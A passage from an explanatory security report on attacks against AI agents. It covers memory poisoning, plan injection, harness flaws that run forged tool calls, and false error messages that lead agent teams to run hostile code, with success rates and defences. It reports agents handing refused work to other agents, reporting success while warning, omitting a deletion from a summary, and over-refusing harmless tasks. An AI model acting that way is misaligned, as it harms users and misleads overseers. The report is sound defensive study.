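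ElizaOS did not record which stored lines the agent had actually produced, and nothing outside the model compared the recipient's address with the one in the user's request.

Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated cryptocurrency tasks, to measure the problem. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks. They tried the same core text for each attack in a tool result and in the agent's memory. They added a persuasive message naming the user and the model to the tool-result version, but only a neutral introduction to the memory version. The table shows results on the trading tasks for two of the models.

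| Model | System prompt | Attack success through a tool result | Attack success through memory | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Default | 75% | 96% | 68 of 78 |
| GPT-4o | Security warnings | 22% | 74% | 71 of 78 |
| GPT-4o | Ask before any transaction | 4% | 44% | 11 of 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Default | under 1% | 74% | 74 of 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Security warnings | under 1% | 57% | 73 of 78 |
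| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Ask before any transaction | under 1% | 36% | 61 of 78 |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted almost every attack in a tool result but followed most of the same attacks when they came from memory, unless its prompt told it to ask first. With that instruction, attacks succeeded less often against both Claude and GPT-4o, but GPT-4o then completed few ordinary tasks, probably because it stopped to ask and nobody in the benchmark answered. The drop in successful attacks on GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence that it recognised them.

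The researchers wrote the false entries directly into memory, so these figures cover only what happens after planting succeeds. The test harness may also explain part of the gap between the two columns. Patlan and colleagues print a transcript in which the retrieved memory arrives in a message tagged as the user's. The gap might be smaller in a harness that tagged memories as tool output, though nobody tested this here.

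Training helped more than prompting. The group fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on about 5,200 examples, some of which contained poisoned memories. Attack success on simpler, single-step tasks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model performed slightly better on ordinary tasks. However, the test attacks resembled those in the training data. Gadgil and colleagues cite an earlier study in which attackers beat 12 published defences by adapting to each one, with success rates above 90%. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues also tested three prompt-injection detectors in the later conference version of *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* and found them of limited help.

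### Injected plans

An attacker can also edit the plan that some agents store. Agent-E has a planner that breaks the user's request into steps and a second component that carries them out in a web browser. After each step, the planner compares progress with the plan. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can change the stored plan but not the user's request, the web pages or the system prompt. They call this attack plan injection.

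Agent-E's planner usually rejected new steps unrelated to the request, such as sending the user's address to a stranger during a recipe search. It more often accepted steps that seemed to follow from the request. In attacks meant to steal personal data, adding a plausible link between the user's task and the theft raised the success rate by 17.7%. Plan injections succeeded up to three times as often as comparable prompt injections, and attacks on requests for an opinion succeeded most often, at 94.7%. Browser-use, an agent without a separate planning layer, followed even crude insertions.

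The attacker does need write access to the plan, which is hard to get if the harness keeps the plan in the memory of a well-protected server. It is easier to get if the plan is stored on the user's device or with an outside storage company. Plans are also easier to protect than notes. Only the planner should write them, so the message authentication code described for LangGraph's checkpoints would expose any outside edit.

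### Claude Code: an install script that rewrites the notes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the developer's computer and keeps notes on each project in a file called MEMORY.md. In the version Cisco examined, the harness put the first 200 lines of this file into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything the user types.

Cisco's attack starts when a developer downloads someone else's code and asks Claude Code to set it up. The agent offers to install the packages the project needs, and the developer agrees. The package manager npm lets a package run a script during installation, a well-known weakness unrelated to AI. Cisco's script overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. It also changed Claude Code's global settings so that a command ran before each prompt and added its output to the context, and it edited the user's shell configuration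 to turn automatic memory back on if the user had disabled it. The changes survived new sessions, new projects and reboots.

Cisco then asked the poisoned agent where to store an API key, a password that one program uses to access another. The agent recommended putting it in the project's source code, where everyone with access to the code could read it, and gave no warning. Claude Code could not distinguish lines the user had approved from lines an install script had written.

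Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. This lowers the authority of a poisoned note, but a script can still write one. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine and any script that runs under it, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

Anthropic has a reasonable case, much like that of LangGraph's maintainers, because a script that can rewrite MEMORY.md can usually steal the developer's keys directly. But poisoned notes keep working after the developer deletes the package, and a virus scanner is unlikely to flag a paragraph of coding advice. Cisco's Idan Habler, in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), warns that one poisoned memory can spread to other users and to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. He wants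 companies to govern memory as strictly as passwords and identities. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* calls the Claude Code flaw MemoryTrap and classifies it as memory and context poisoning, which has its own category in OWASP's list of ten main risks for agents.

### One email is enough

Cisco's attack needed a script on the victim's machine. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) showed that a single email was enough to plant a false memory. The researchers trained a small language model, MemGhost, to write such emails, using a simplified copy of a personal agent. The attacker never sees how the real agent reacts and gets only one attempt.

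An attack counted as a success only if the agent saved the false memory, its reply gave the user no sign of this, and the memory changed its behaviour in a later session. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes one test case in which the false memory raised the user's daily limit on the payment service Zelle to $10,000. The table gives the success rates over 56 cases not used to train MemGhost. The agent checks the mail on a schedule in background runs and at the user's request in foreground runs, where the user reads the reply.

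| Harness | Model | Background | Foreground |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| OpenClaw | Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| OpenClaw | MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| NanoClaw | GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 78.6% |
| Hermes | GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 51.8% |
| Agent built on the Claude Code SDK | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| Agent built on the Claude Code SDK | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

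Replacing the memory files with Mem0, a vector-based store, made little difference. The attack still succeeded in 85.7% of background runs on both OpenClaw and Hermes. MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false memory almost every time, but it did well in the foreground because its reasoning tended to appear in the reply, where the user could see it.

Existing defences did poorly. DataSentinel, which scans incoming text, missed about 92% of the emails. AgentDoG, which reviews everything the agent did, missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% on the Claude Code SDK agent. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside data, still saved the false memory in 49% of cases. The tests leave out spam filters, because each test starts with the email already in the inbox.

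By contrast, Gadgil and colleagues found it hard to make Claude Code (with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7) or OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5) overwrite its own memory files with outside content. But they tried this only in early exploration, without a trained attacker. Zhang and colleagues also found that a blunt request to quietly save something failed every time against GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. Most likely, current agents resist crude attempts but remain vulnerable to optimised ones, although differences between the harnesses may also have affected the results.

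Gadgil and colleagues therefore planted the entries themselves and ran each test ten times. Neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 ever followed a planted rule to expose the user's private login key. Both usually followed a note to install an outdated package with known security flaws, Opus in nine trials and GPT-5.5 in eight. GPT-5.5 also recommended a planted credit card in all ten trials, while Opus never did. The package result suggests a limit to Anthropic's fix, because Opus followed the note even though the harness did not load that file automatically and the agent had to open it.

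When the researchers ran several sessions in a row, the planted text was still there at the end in 97% of Opus's runs, because Opus tended to warn the user but leave the file unchanged. A weaker model that later opens the same project could then follow the planted text.

Attackers have also used memory poisoning outside the laboratory. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on malicious add-ons for OpenClaw that wrote to its memory files in order to persist.

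### Labels, separate stores, signatures, expiry and review

A provenance label records where an entry came from. SafeHarness, a defensive system (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *SAFEHARNESS*), attaches one to each piece of content, along with a trust level. Tool results and retrieved documents get low trust, while the user's input and messages from other agents get medium trust. The whole system, which has several other layers, cut attack success by about 42% on average.

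Labels do little if only the model reads them, because it can ignore them. Patlan and colleagues put a warning in front of every retrieved memory in CrAIBench, and the attacks in the table above succeeded despite it. A harness can enforce a label in code, for example by leaving out every note that came from an email whenever the pay tool is available. The label also has to carry over when text is rewritten, so if the assistant condenses ten emails into one note, the note should get the lowest trust level among them. SafeHarness's default for messages between agents looks risky because text from a web page could rise from low to medium trust when one agent passes it to another.

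Separate stores for each user would have stopped the ElizaOS attack, because a stranger's message on Discord would never have reached another user's session on X. But ElizaOS agents serve online communities, and they use shared memory to remind members of what the group decided earlier. Separation also depends on permissions, and some platforms let one agent write to another's memory by default. Per-user stores would not stop MemGhost, which puts the false memory in the victim's own store. Dividing memory by task as well would help against MemGhost, if the agent never loaded notes from reading mail while making payments.

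Signed entries, like the authentication tags on checkpoints, make an attacker's direct edits to the database detectable. They would have protected Claude Code less, because a script running with the user's permissions can often read the secret key too.

A signature also cannot show that an entry is true. Suppose a thief takes over the paper supplier's mailbox and tells the invoice assistant that the supplier has changed banks. The email passes every check on its sender because it comes from the supplier's real account. The assistant saves the new account number, and the harness signs the note. A week later, the harness finds the signature valid because nobody has altered the note since it was signed, and the money goes to the thief. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about email authentication, which confirms that a domain authorised a message but not that an agent should remember its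 contents. To find the lie, someone has to check the claim against a source the thief doesn't control, perhaps by calling the phone number the company already had on file.

Expiry dates limit how long a poisoned entry can stay in memory, but they offer no protection before that date and also delete useful memories. An entry may also be copied elsewhere before it expires. In one test by Gadgil and colleagues, GPT-5.2 did not run the planted installation command but copied the instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that Codex loads in every session. Deleting the original entry on schedule would have left the copy in place.

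Review before writing is probably the most useful of these measures for important entries, such as bank details or standing rules. Gadgil and colleagues recommend it for files that shape an agent's general behaviour. They also recommend a rule that low-trust notes may supply facts but never override safety rules. Zhang and colleagues tested a weak form of review in which the user asked the agent to report what it had done. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the attack's rate of complete success in the foreground fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false memory in 68% of cases, but it usually revealed that it had. On the Claude Code SDK agent with Sonnet 4.6, the attack still succeeded 23% of the time.

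The harness would be safer if it showed the user the exact text before saving it, without relying on the model's account. For background runs, it could hold new entries until the user returns. People will still approve some false entries that look plausible, and reviewing entries one at a time can miss a gradual change. *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, written for Homeland Security News Wire by one of the researchers, describes a University of Calgary study of 2,614 simulated attacks. In that study, attacks that shifted an agent's behaviour slowly could pass checks on individual steps and show their effect only in later interactions.

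## Amazon, Google and Vercel: tools run without a model decision

At Black Hat in August 2026, researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented a pattern of flaws they call CoreBreak. They found that harness software from Amazon, Google and Vercel would run a tool call without checking that the model had produced it. The attacker therefore doesn't have to influence the model, whereas a poisoned memory does harm only if the model acts on it. On several of the attack paths the model never ran, according to The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026).

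The invoice assistant's harness should send a payment only after the model has output a call to the pay tool. A harness with a CoreBreak flaw also accepts a correctly formatted call from another source, such as a message the attacker wrote. Safeguards attached to the model then have no effect, including a system prompt that tells the assistant to ask before any transaction, training against injected instructions, and filters on what the model reads or writes. A check inside the payment tool, such as a limit on the amount, still works.

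The four numbered flaws have different preconditions. All the scores use CVSS 4.0.

| Product | Flaw | What an attacker needed | Score | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness | CVE-2026-18830 | Permission to send requests to the harness | 8.6 | By July 31, 2026, on Amazon's servers |
| Google Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python | CVE-2026-18236 | A way to add or change events in the session history | 9.3 | July 16, 2026, in version 2.5.0 |
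| Vercel *harness-codex* | CVE-2026-64650 | Code already running in the agent's Linux sandbox | 6.3 | July 10, 2026, in version 1.0.29 |
| Vercel *harness-opencode* | CVE-2026-64651 | Code already running in the agent's Linux sandbox | 6.3 | July 10, 2026, in version 1.0.28 |

The advisories do not address whether anyone used these flaws against a real system before the fixes. Ingber and Ivgi sent their demonstration code to the vendors and have not published it.

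### Amazon: a tool call in the caller's own message

AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running agents, includes a ready-made harness. A customer's application sends this harness a list of messages, which can contain text, tool calls and tool results. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains that if the last message contained a tool call, the harness could run the named tool directly. The harness did not check whether the model or the caller had written that message.

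The attacker had to be an authenticated user, though INCIBE-CERT's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) lists the required privileges as low. People with no AWS account might also have been able to supply the tool call if an application logged in with its own credentials and forwarded its users' messages unchanged.

AWS's servers now reject a request whose final message contains a tool call, whichever tool it names. Customers didn't have to install anything. Callers can still send tool results, because some tools run in the caller's own program. When the model calls one of these tools, the harness stores the call in the session and resumes only when it receives a matching result in that session, according to AWS's *Security and access controls*.

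On that page, AWS also promises that "Tools run only as a result of model reasoning". This protects customers only if they can trust the model that answers. A request can contain settings that send the model's input to a different provider or address, and AWS does not filter them. Whoever runs the server at that address could presumably return any tool call, and the harness would treat it as the model's output. AWS advises customers to remove such settings from requests by people they don't fully trust.

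### "Limited to the tools configured"

AWS pointed out in its bulletin that an attacker could reach only the tools the customer had set up, which limited the damage to what those tools could do. If the customer had set up none, the attacker had nothing to run.

The action space matters more here than in a prompt injection attack. An attacker who injects text has to get the model to choose a harmful action, and a well-trained model may refuse nearly every time. An attacker who bypasses the model can choose any action in the set, including ones the model would never choose, so tests of how often a model refuses don't measure this risk.

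The action space also depends on the arguments passed to each tool, and the attacker could choose both the tool and its arguments. An attacker could still empty the company's bank account through a harness whose only tool pays any amount to any account.

AgentCore's built-in tools include a shell, which runs operating-system commands. Each session has its own small virtual machine, and any code inside it can obtain the credentials of the role under which the harness runs, according to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*. AWS offers a separate interface for running commands directly and advises against giving access to everyone who may invoke an agent. On a harness with the shell tool, the flaw would have let anyone who could invoke the agent run commands directly. "Limited to the tools configured" is therefore reassuring only if the customer's tools are narrow, which systems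 such as Progent and CaMeL aim to ensure.

### Google: approvals that didn't match the request

Google's ADK is a toolkit for building agents. Its tool confirmation feature lets a developer require approval from a person or a supervising system before a particular tool runs. In one example from the documentation, a finance assistant needs confirmation for any reimbursement above 1,000. The harness pauses the call and requests confirmation. The answer enters the session history as an event, and the harness then continues.

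Before version 2.5.0, ADK did not check that the approved tool belonged to the running agent or that the tool required approval. It also did not compare the approved arguments with those of the original call, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of flaws. An attacker who could add events to the history could forge an approval and make the harness run a tool without authorization. If a manager approved a reimbursement of 1,200 to one employee, for example, ADK did not ensure that the approval applied only to that payment. The patch added all three checks.

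Google's score of 9.3 assumes that an attacker needs no account, which may not be true of every application, because a company may let only its own software write to the session history. AWS described the agent's own tool list as a limit on what an attacker could run, and The Hacker News applies that limit to all three vendors. It may not have held here, because the software did not check whether the tool belonged to the agent.

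Version 2.5.0 fixed a second flaw, which has no CVE number. ADK's optional mode for resuming interrupted runs accepted tool calls inside messages marked as the user's. ADK now rejects those calls. Ingber and Ivgi said Google gave a number only to the approval flaw because it affected the default configuration. Upgrading fixes both flaws, but a company that copies only the CVE's patch into an older version would still have the second one. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) lists every version before 2.5.0 as affected.

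### Vercel: a program mistaken for an approved helper

Vercel, a web-hosting company, publishes a toolkit called the AI SDK. Two of its packages let an application run the coding agents Codex and OpenCode inside a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the code in it from everything else. The agent may still need things from outside, such as a password or a way to deploy a website. The application offers these as tools, and a relay carries the agent's requests out of the sandbox.

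To distinguish the agent's helper program from everything else in the sandbox, the relay checked each process's command line, the text used to start it. If the text contained the file path of an approved helper script, the relay accepted the request (NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* and NVD's *CVE-2026-64651 Detail*). But a file path is not secret and does not prove which program is running, so malicious code in the sandbox could pass the check and use the application's tools to look up secrets, deploy software or call cloud services.

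Vercel removed this check. The relay now watches for tool calls from the model and creates a short-lived authorization for each one. The authorization works once, and only for that tool name and input. The relay rejects any other request from a program.

The score of 6.3 reflects that the attacker must already be running code in the sandbox, although the same rating puts the possible harm to other systems at high. That condition is fairly easy to meet with a coding agent, which routinely installs packages written by strangers. Cisco's attack on Claude Code's memory, for example, began with a package's install script. Sandboxes exist largely to contain such code, so the score probably understates the risk for anyone who used the affected packages on unfamiliar projects. The advisories recommended that users who couldn't upgrade avoid untrusted code or give the agent only harmless tools.

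The public record for the Codex flaw names the OpenCode package in its description, so a company that searches by package name could upgrade the wrong one.

### Why a harness may run a tool without asking the model

Running a tool without a new model call is sometimes correct. Suppose the invoice assistant's model outputs a call to pay a supplier $4,000, and the harness waits overnight for a manager's approval. Once the manager approves, the harness has to run that exact call. Calling the model again would take time and money, and the model might output a different amount, which the manager has not approved.

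The harness therefore needs a way to find the pending call. A simple method is to look at the end of the history:

```
if last message contains a tool call:
    run it                      # assumes the model wrote it
else:
    output = model(context)
```

This is safe as long as only the harness can write to the history. It becomes a flaw when the history comes from a caller, because a tool call the caller wrote looks the same as one the model generated earlier.

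The Python version of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, has such a shortcut. According to Ingber and Ivgi, AWS built the AgentCore harness on Strands. The fix for AgentCore did not change Strands, and The Hacker News found the shortcut still in its code on August 5, 2026. In April, someone had proposed removing it and warned about tool calls from outside, but the project closed the proposal on June 19 without adopting it.

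### Whose flaw is it?

AWS told the researchers that this behaviour is the customer's responsibility under its shared-responsibility model, which divides security duties between AWS and its customers. AWS changed the documentation but not the code. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* now states, "An agent treats its message history as trusted input." It warns that a tool call in the last message runs directly, so whoever wrote the call chooses the tool and the arguments. Developers should build the history from their own application's records and never from input that a caller can influence.

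The argument for this position is reasonable. An application's developer can determine whether a list of messages came from a protected database or a stranger's browser, but the toolkit that receives it cannot. Many Strands applications are not exposed because they pass the agent only a line of text from the user. Removing the shortcut could also break applications that use it to resume their own saved runs.

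A stricter toolkit would not make untrusted history safe either. A caller could still insert a false tool result, such as a supplier's new bank account, and the model might treat it as real. Strands documents this danger too, and provides code that removes tool calls from the end of a history. The code has to check again after each deletion because the new last message may also contain a tool call.

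The case against AWS's position is stronger. Directly above the shortcut, Strands has narrower code that restores a tool call the agent itself stored before an interruption, so a safer way to resume at least some runs already exists. If Ingber and Ivgi are right about what AgentCore runs on, AWS's own engineers also passed callers' messages to Strands without removing tool calls. It seems unrealistic to expect every customer to avoid the same mistake.

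Other vendors have treated similar behaviour as a flaw in the toolkit. Google changed ADK to reject tool calls in users' messages. In June 2026 Vercel fixed a separate flaw in its AI SDK. The SDK rebuilt approved tool calls from a history sent by the user's browser and ran them without rechecking them (*github vercel/ai ai@6.0.202*). Vercel credited Anthropic's model Claude and Anthropic's security team with finding the flaw.

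The disagreement makes affected applications harder to find. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, points out in *Who Authorized That Tool Call?* that the Strands behaviour has no patched version. A dependency scanner can detect that an application uses Strands, but not whether it passes untrusted history to Strands, so someone has to trace where the messages come from. Customers who run their own agent code on AgentCore without the ready-made harness also have to do this, because AWS does not filter tool calls from their requests.

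### Binding each execution to a model output

The general rule is to run a tool call only if it matches a recorded model output, with the same arguments and in the same session. In outline:

```
when the model outputs a call:
    save (session, call id, tool, exact arguments, expiry, unused)

when anything asks to run a call:
    record = find saved call with this session and call id
    refuse if there is no record, or it has expired or been used
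    refuse if the tool or arguments differ from the record
    apply the usual permission and approval checks
    mark the record as used
    run the tool
```

The session matters because a call from one customer's conversation should not run in another's. The exact arguments matter because an approval to pay $4,000 should not cover $40,000. Marking the record as used prevents a second request from paying the same invoice.

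Vercel's new relay comes closest to this design. Google's patch compares an approval with the call in the session history. AWS's fix is narrower. It blocks tool calls in one position without establishing where every call came from, but it closes the path the researchers reported.

The record also has to be somewhere the attacker can't write, or they could forge the original call along with the approval. If the history has to pass through the user's browser, the server can protect it with a message authentication code, like the one described for LangGraph's checkpoints. Vercel's *AI SDK 7* offers this as an option that ties an approval to the original tool inputs, but it is off by default. Without it, the SDK still checks that the arguments have a valid form and whether the tool needs approval, but neither check shows that anyone approved this particular call.

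Vercel's first signing scheme joined the fields of a tool call with line breaks before signing them. A field could itself contain a line break, so two different calls could produce the same bytes, and one signature would be valid for both. Vercel fixed this in July 2026 by encoding the fields so that different calls always produce different bytes (*github vercel/ai ai@7.0.36*).

Some tool runs, such as a nightly backup or an administrator's command, legitimately start without a model. Wysopal allows for this by asking for evidence of either the model's output or "some other trusted source of authority". A harness can give such runs their own record that names the person or program that ordered them.

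Investigators can use the same records. trackr.live's *CoreBreak* suggests searching logs for tool runs with no model call earlier in the same turn. The search has to check each tool run separately, because otherwise one genuine model call at the start of a log could hide a forged tool call later. A run that resumes after an approval may cause a false alarm if the original model call is in an earlier log.

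Binding proves only that the model output the call. If malicious instructions in an invoice cause the model to pay the wrong account, the harness will still find a valid record of the model's call. The rule also doesn't determine which agent should act next in a team, where a message can redirect the work even though a model produced every tool call.

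## AutoGen and Magentic-One: messages that redirect a team of agents

An attacker who can influence which agent in a team acts next may be able to run a program on the user's machine. Suppose the company replaces its invoice assistant with a team. One agent browses the web, one opens files, one writes code and one runs it, perhaps to add up spreadsheets. An orchestrator reads their reports and decides who acts next. Invoices from strangers are opened by the file agent, not the agent that runs code, but the orchestrator acts on the file agent's reports.

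Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov call the resulting attack control-flow hijacking in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025). Control flow is the order in which a program's steps run, which in a team of agents means the order in which the agents act.

### How a false error message reaches the agent that runs code

AutoGen's Magentic-One team has an orchestrator model that keeps a task ledger, a running record of the plan and the progress so far. The Selector orchestrator works similarly but has no ledger. In outline, both do this:

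```
repeat until the orchestrator decides the request is complete:
    agent, task = orchestrator(user's request, shared history)
    report      = agent(task)
    add report to shared history
```

An agent's report mixes what the agent found, which Triedman and colleagues call data, with how the work went, which they call metadata. When an ordinary program opens a file, the operating system returns any error separately from the file's contents, so text in the file cannot pass for an error. An agent's report is a single piece of text, so if a file contains something resembling an error message, the report may look as though the agent failed to open it.

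In the simplest attack, a user asks the team to show a file. The file agent opens it, finds a fake error message, and reports to the orchestrator that nobody can view the contents without running the file as a program. The orchestrator is designed to work around problems, so it assigns the file to the agent that runs code. The file also contains a real program, which then runs with all of that agent's permissions.

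The file agent is a confused deputy here, even though it may only have reported what it saw. Its report turns a claim by the file's unknown author into a status update from a member of the team, which the researchers compare to laundering. No check outside the models compared the new assignment with the user's request, which was to read a file, not run one. The harness also kept no record that the only reason for running the file came from the file itself.

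### Success rates on models from 2024

Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, another framework for teams of agents, with four models released in 2024. The hostile program was a short, undisguised script that would give the attacker a command line on the user's machine. The researchers changed the code-running agent so that it left a harmless marker instead of running the script.

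The table shows the results for a web page that led the team to download and open a hostile file. Each figure covers three styles of false error and two wordings of the user's request, with ten trials of each combination.

| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
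| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper also gives averages of 45% to 64%, but most of these do not match the mean of the per-model figures, so the individual figures are a better guide.

The attack also worked through other inputs. When it was in a file already on the user's computer, it succeeded in 97% of trials against Magentic-One with GPT-4o, but in 3% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Pages that contained both the false error and the program led to success in 0% to 37% of trials on AutoGen, depending on the model and orchestrator. A screenshot of the hostile page, which has no text for a filter to read, led to success in 0% to 65%. The agents occasionally ran the program after transcribing a video in which the researchers read the attack aloud.

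The same models often refused when the user openly asked for such a program. GPT-4o never ran it on direct request, GPT-4o-mini ran it in 6% of trials, and the two Gemini models ran it in 37% and 41%. Three indirect prompt injection templates from earlier research succeeded in at most 1% of trials wherever the researchers tested them.

The paper concludes that control-flow hijacking is a new kind of attack, distinct from prompt injection. This seems a little strong, since a false error message with an instruction to run a file fits the usual definition of prompt injection. The researchers also wrote the message for teams that can run code, while the older templates were generic, so some of the difference in success rates may come from better tailoring. Still, the comparison shows that low success rates for standard injections are weak evidence of how a team handles a plausible error.

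Round-Robin has no orchestrator to deceive because its agents act in a fixed order, yet with three of the four models, the attack succeeded at least as often against it as against Magentic-One. Every agent reads the shared history, and the agent that runs code always gets a turn. A fixed order therefore doesn't prevent the attack if one of the agents will run whatever code earlier messages contain.

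### Agents that declined while the team went ahead

In some trials, the team ran malicious code even though an agent had recognised the danger. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the code. The file agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning that nobody should execute it, and the next agent executed it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code.

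Another CrewAI orchestrator reasoned that running the file might be unsafe and planned to find a safe way to read it. It tested its approach on a dummy file, identified that this was not the file the user wanted, then returned to the hostile file and ran it.

Refusal training works on one model's output at a time. An orchestrator may treat a refusal as another obstacle to completing the task and give the work to another agent. A harness could stop the whole run when an agent refuses on safety grounds, but it would need a separate signal for this, since a warning inside a report can easily be missed. The run would also stop whenever an agent refused harmless work.

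Orchestrators can miss harm that sub-agents have already done. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a web page contained an instruction to delete a file. Two sub-agents obeyed it while summarising the page. The orchestrator, Minimax-M3, accepted both sub-agents' reports and gave the user a confident summary that did not mention the deletion.

### What later tests found on newer models

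Newer models resist the standard injections much better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted AgentDojo, a common set of injection tests, to teams with an orchestrator. With no defence outside the models, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none of 949 with GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that stronger attacks adapted to the model might still work. Fable 5 also refused more than half of the harmless tasks, possibly because it recognised the benchmark.

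Attacks succeed more often when they look like help with a genuine problem. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, gave the same tools either to a single agent or to a CrewAI team. The user asked for a purchase and told the agent to look online for a fix if anything went wrong. The checkout page returned an error, and a forum post planted by the attacker offered a fix that sent the user's login session to the attacker's site. In the team, the shopping agent passed the problem to a researcher, which passed the supposed fix to the agent that handles files.

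| Model | Attack success, single agent | Attack success, team |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost most of its resistance when the work was divided among agents. By the time the file agent uploaded the data, it no longer had the context that would have shown what the file contained. GPT-5.2 became more resistant, but hardly out of caution, since in most of the failed attacks on the GPT teams an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool. Security warnings in the prompts reduced the attack success rate to zero for the Sonnet 4.6 team but barely changed it for the GPT-5.2 team.

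Malla and Siby also found an attack that works only on teams. Two hostile sites caused two agents to hand the same task back and forth until the run crashed. The attack succeeded in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2 and none with Sonnet 4.6.

In the most recent test, *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) placed forged records among genuine ones and asked two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 180 questions about invented facts. Claude Code's orchestrator ran on Opus 5 and its sub-agents on the cheaper Haiku 4.5. When the orchestrator searched the files itself, a set of five forged documents misled it once. When it had to rely on a Haiku sub-agent's report, it gave the forged answer 75 times. When the sub-agent also ran on Opus 5, the orchestrator never gave the forged answer.

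The sub-agent's reports often omitted the warning signs. Opus 5 noticed that the forged record lacked the usual reference line in all 180 runs in which it opened the file, but Haiku's reports mentioned this in only 96. In the researchers' simulations, models also adopted the same false text more often when it came as a sub-agent's result (85% of cases) than when it came as a message from a peer (46%).

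Neither coding agent followed explicit instructions hidden in the files, and the experiment measured wrong answers, not code execution. The researchers also forced the orchestrators to delegate. Even a strong orchestrator can miss forgeries on its own, as Codex accepted one type in 172 of 180 runs without any sub-agent. But a false error, like a forged record, is a claim about the world, so the result gives some reason to think that the 2025 attack could survive in a subtler form. None of these later tests repeats the 2025 experiment, in which a false error leads a team of agents to run a program.

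### Enforcing a graph of permitted hand-offs

Jha, Triedman and Shmatikov, with Justin Wagle, published a further paper in 2026 on breaking and repairing defences against control-flow hijacking. One structural defence is a graph of permitted hand-offs, which the harness enforces regardless of what the orchestrator outputs. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the control graph and distinguishes it from the message graph, which determines who receives each output. AutoGen's Round-Robin uses a fixed control graph but does not restrict the message graph.

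A list of permitted pairs is not enough for a team with an orchestrator. The file agent has to report to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator may have good reasons to call the agent that runs code. Each hand-off is legitimate by itself, but together they form the attack. The graph therefore has to describe the whole route for the current task:

```
task:  show the user a file
route: start -> file agent -> orchestrator's answer -> end

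before each hand-off:
    if the route has no edge from this step to the requested one:
        refuse, then stop or ask the user
```

An orchestrator misled by the false error can still try to call the agent that runs code, but the harness blocks the call because the route has no such step. The harness has to finalize the route before any agent reads outside content, or the hostile file could influence the route too.

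Computer scientists call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that a program can follow only the paths that a policy permitted in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied whether a team of agents has this property if every member has it. They protected an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent with CaMeL, a design in which a model writes an agent's plan as a short program before the agent sees any untrusted data. They then asked the team to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants.

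The attack still succeeded. A hostile instruction in the database passed into the summary, which the orchestrator included in its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the message as its user's request, so it added a step to its plan that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The task needed every hand-off between agents, so a graph of permitted hand-offs would have allowed them all.

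The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each hand-off into an instruction and a set of values. The model that writes the receiving agent's plan gets only the instruction, and the harness rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, average attack success was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent separately reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and splitting the hand-offs reduced it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the reductions were smaller, at 13.4 and 0.85 points.

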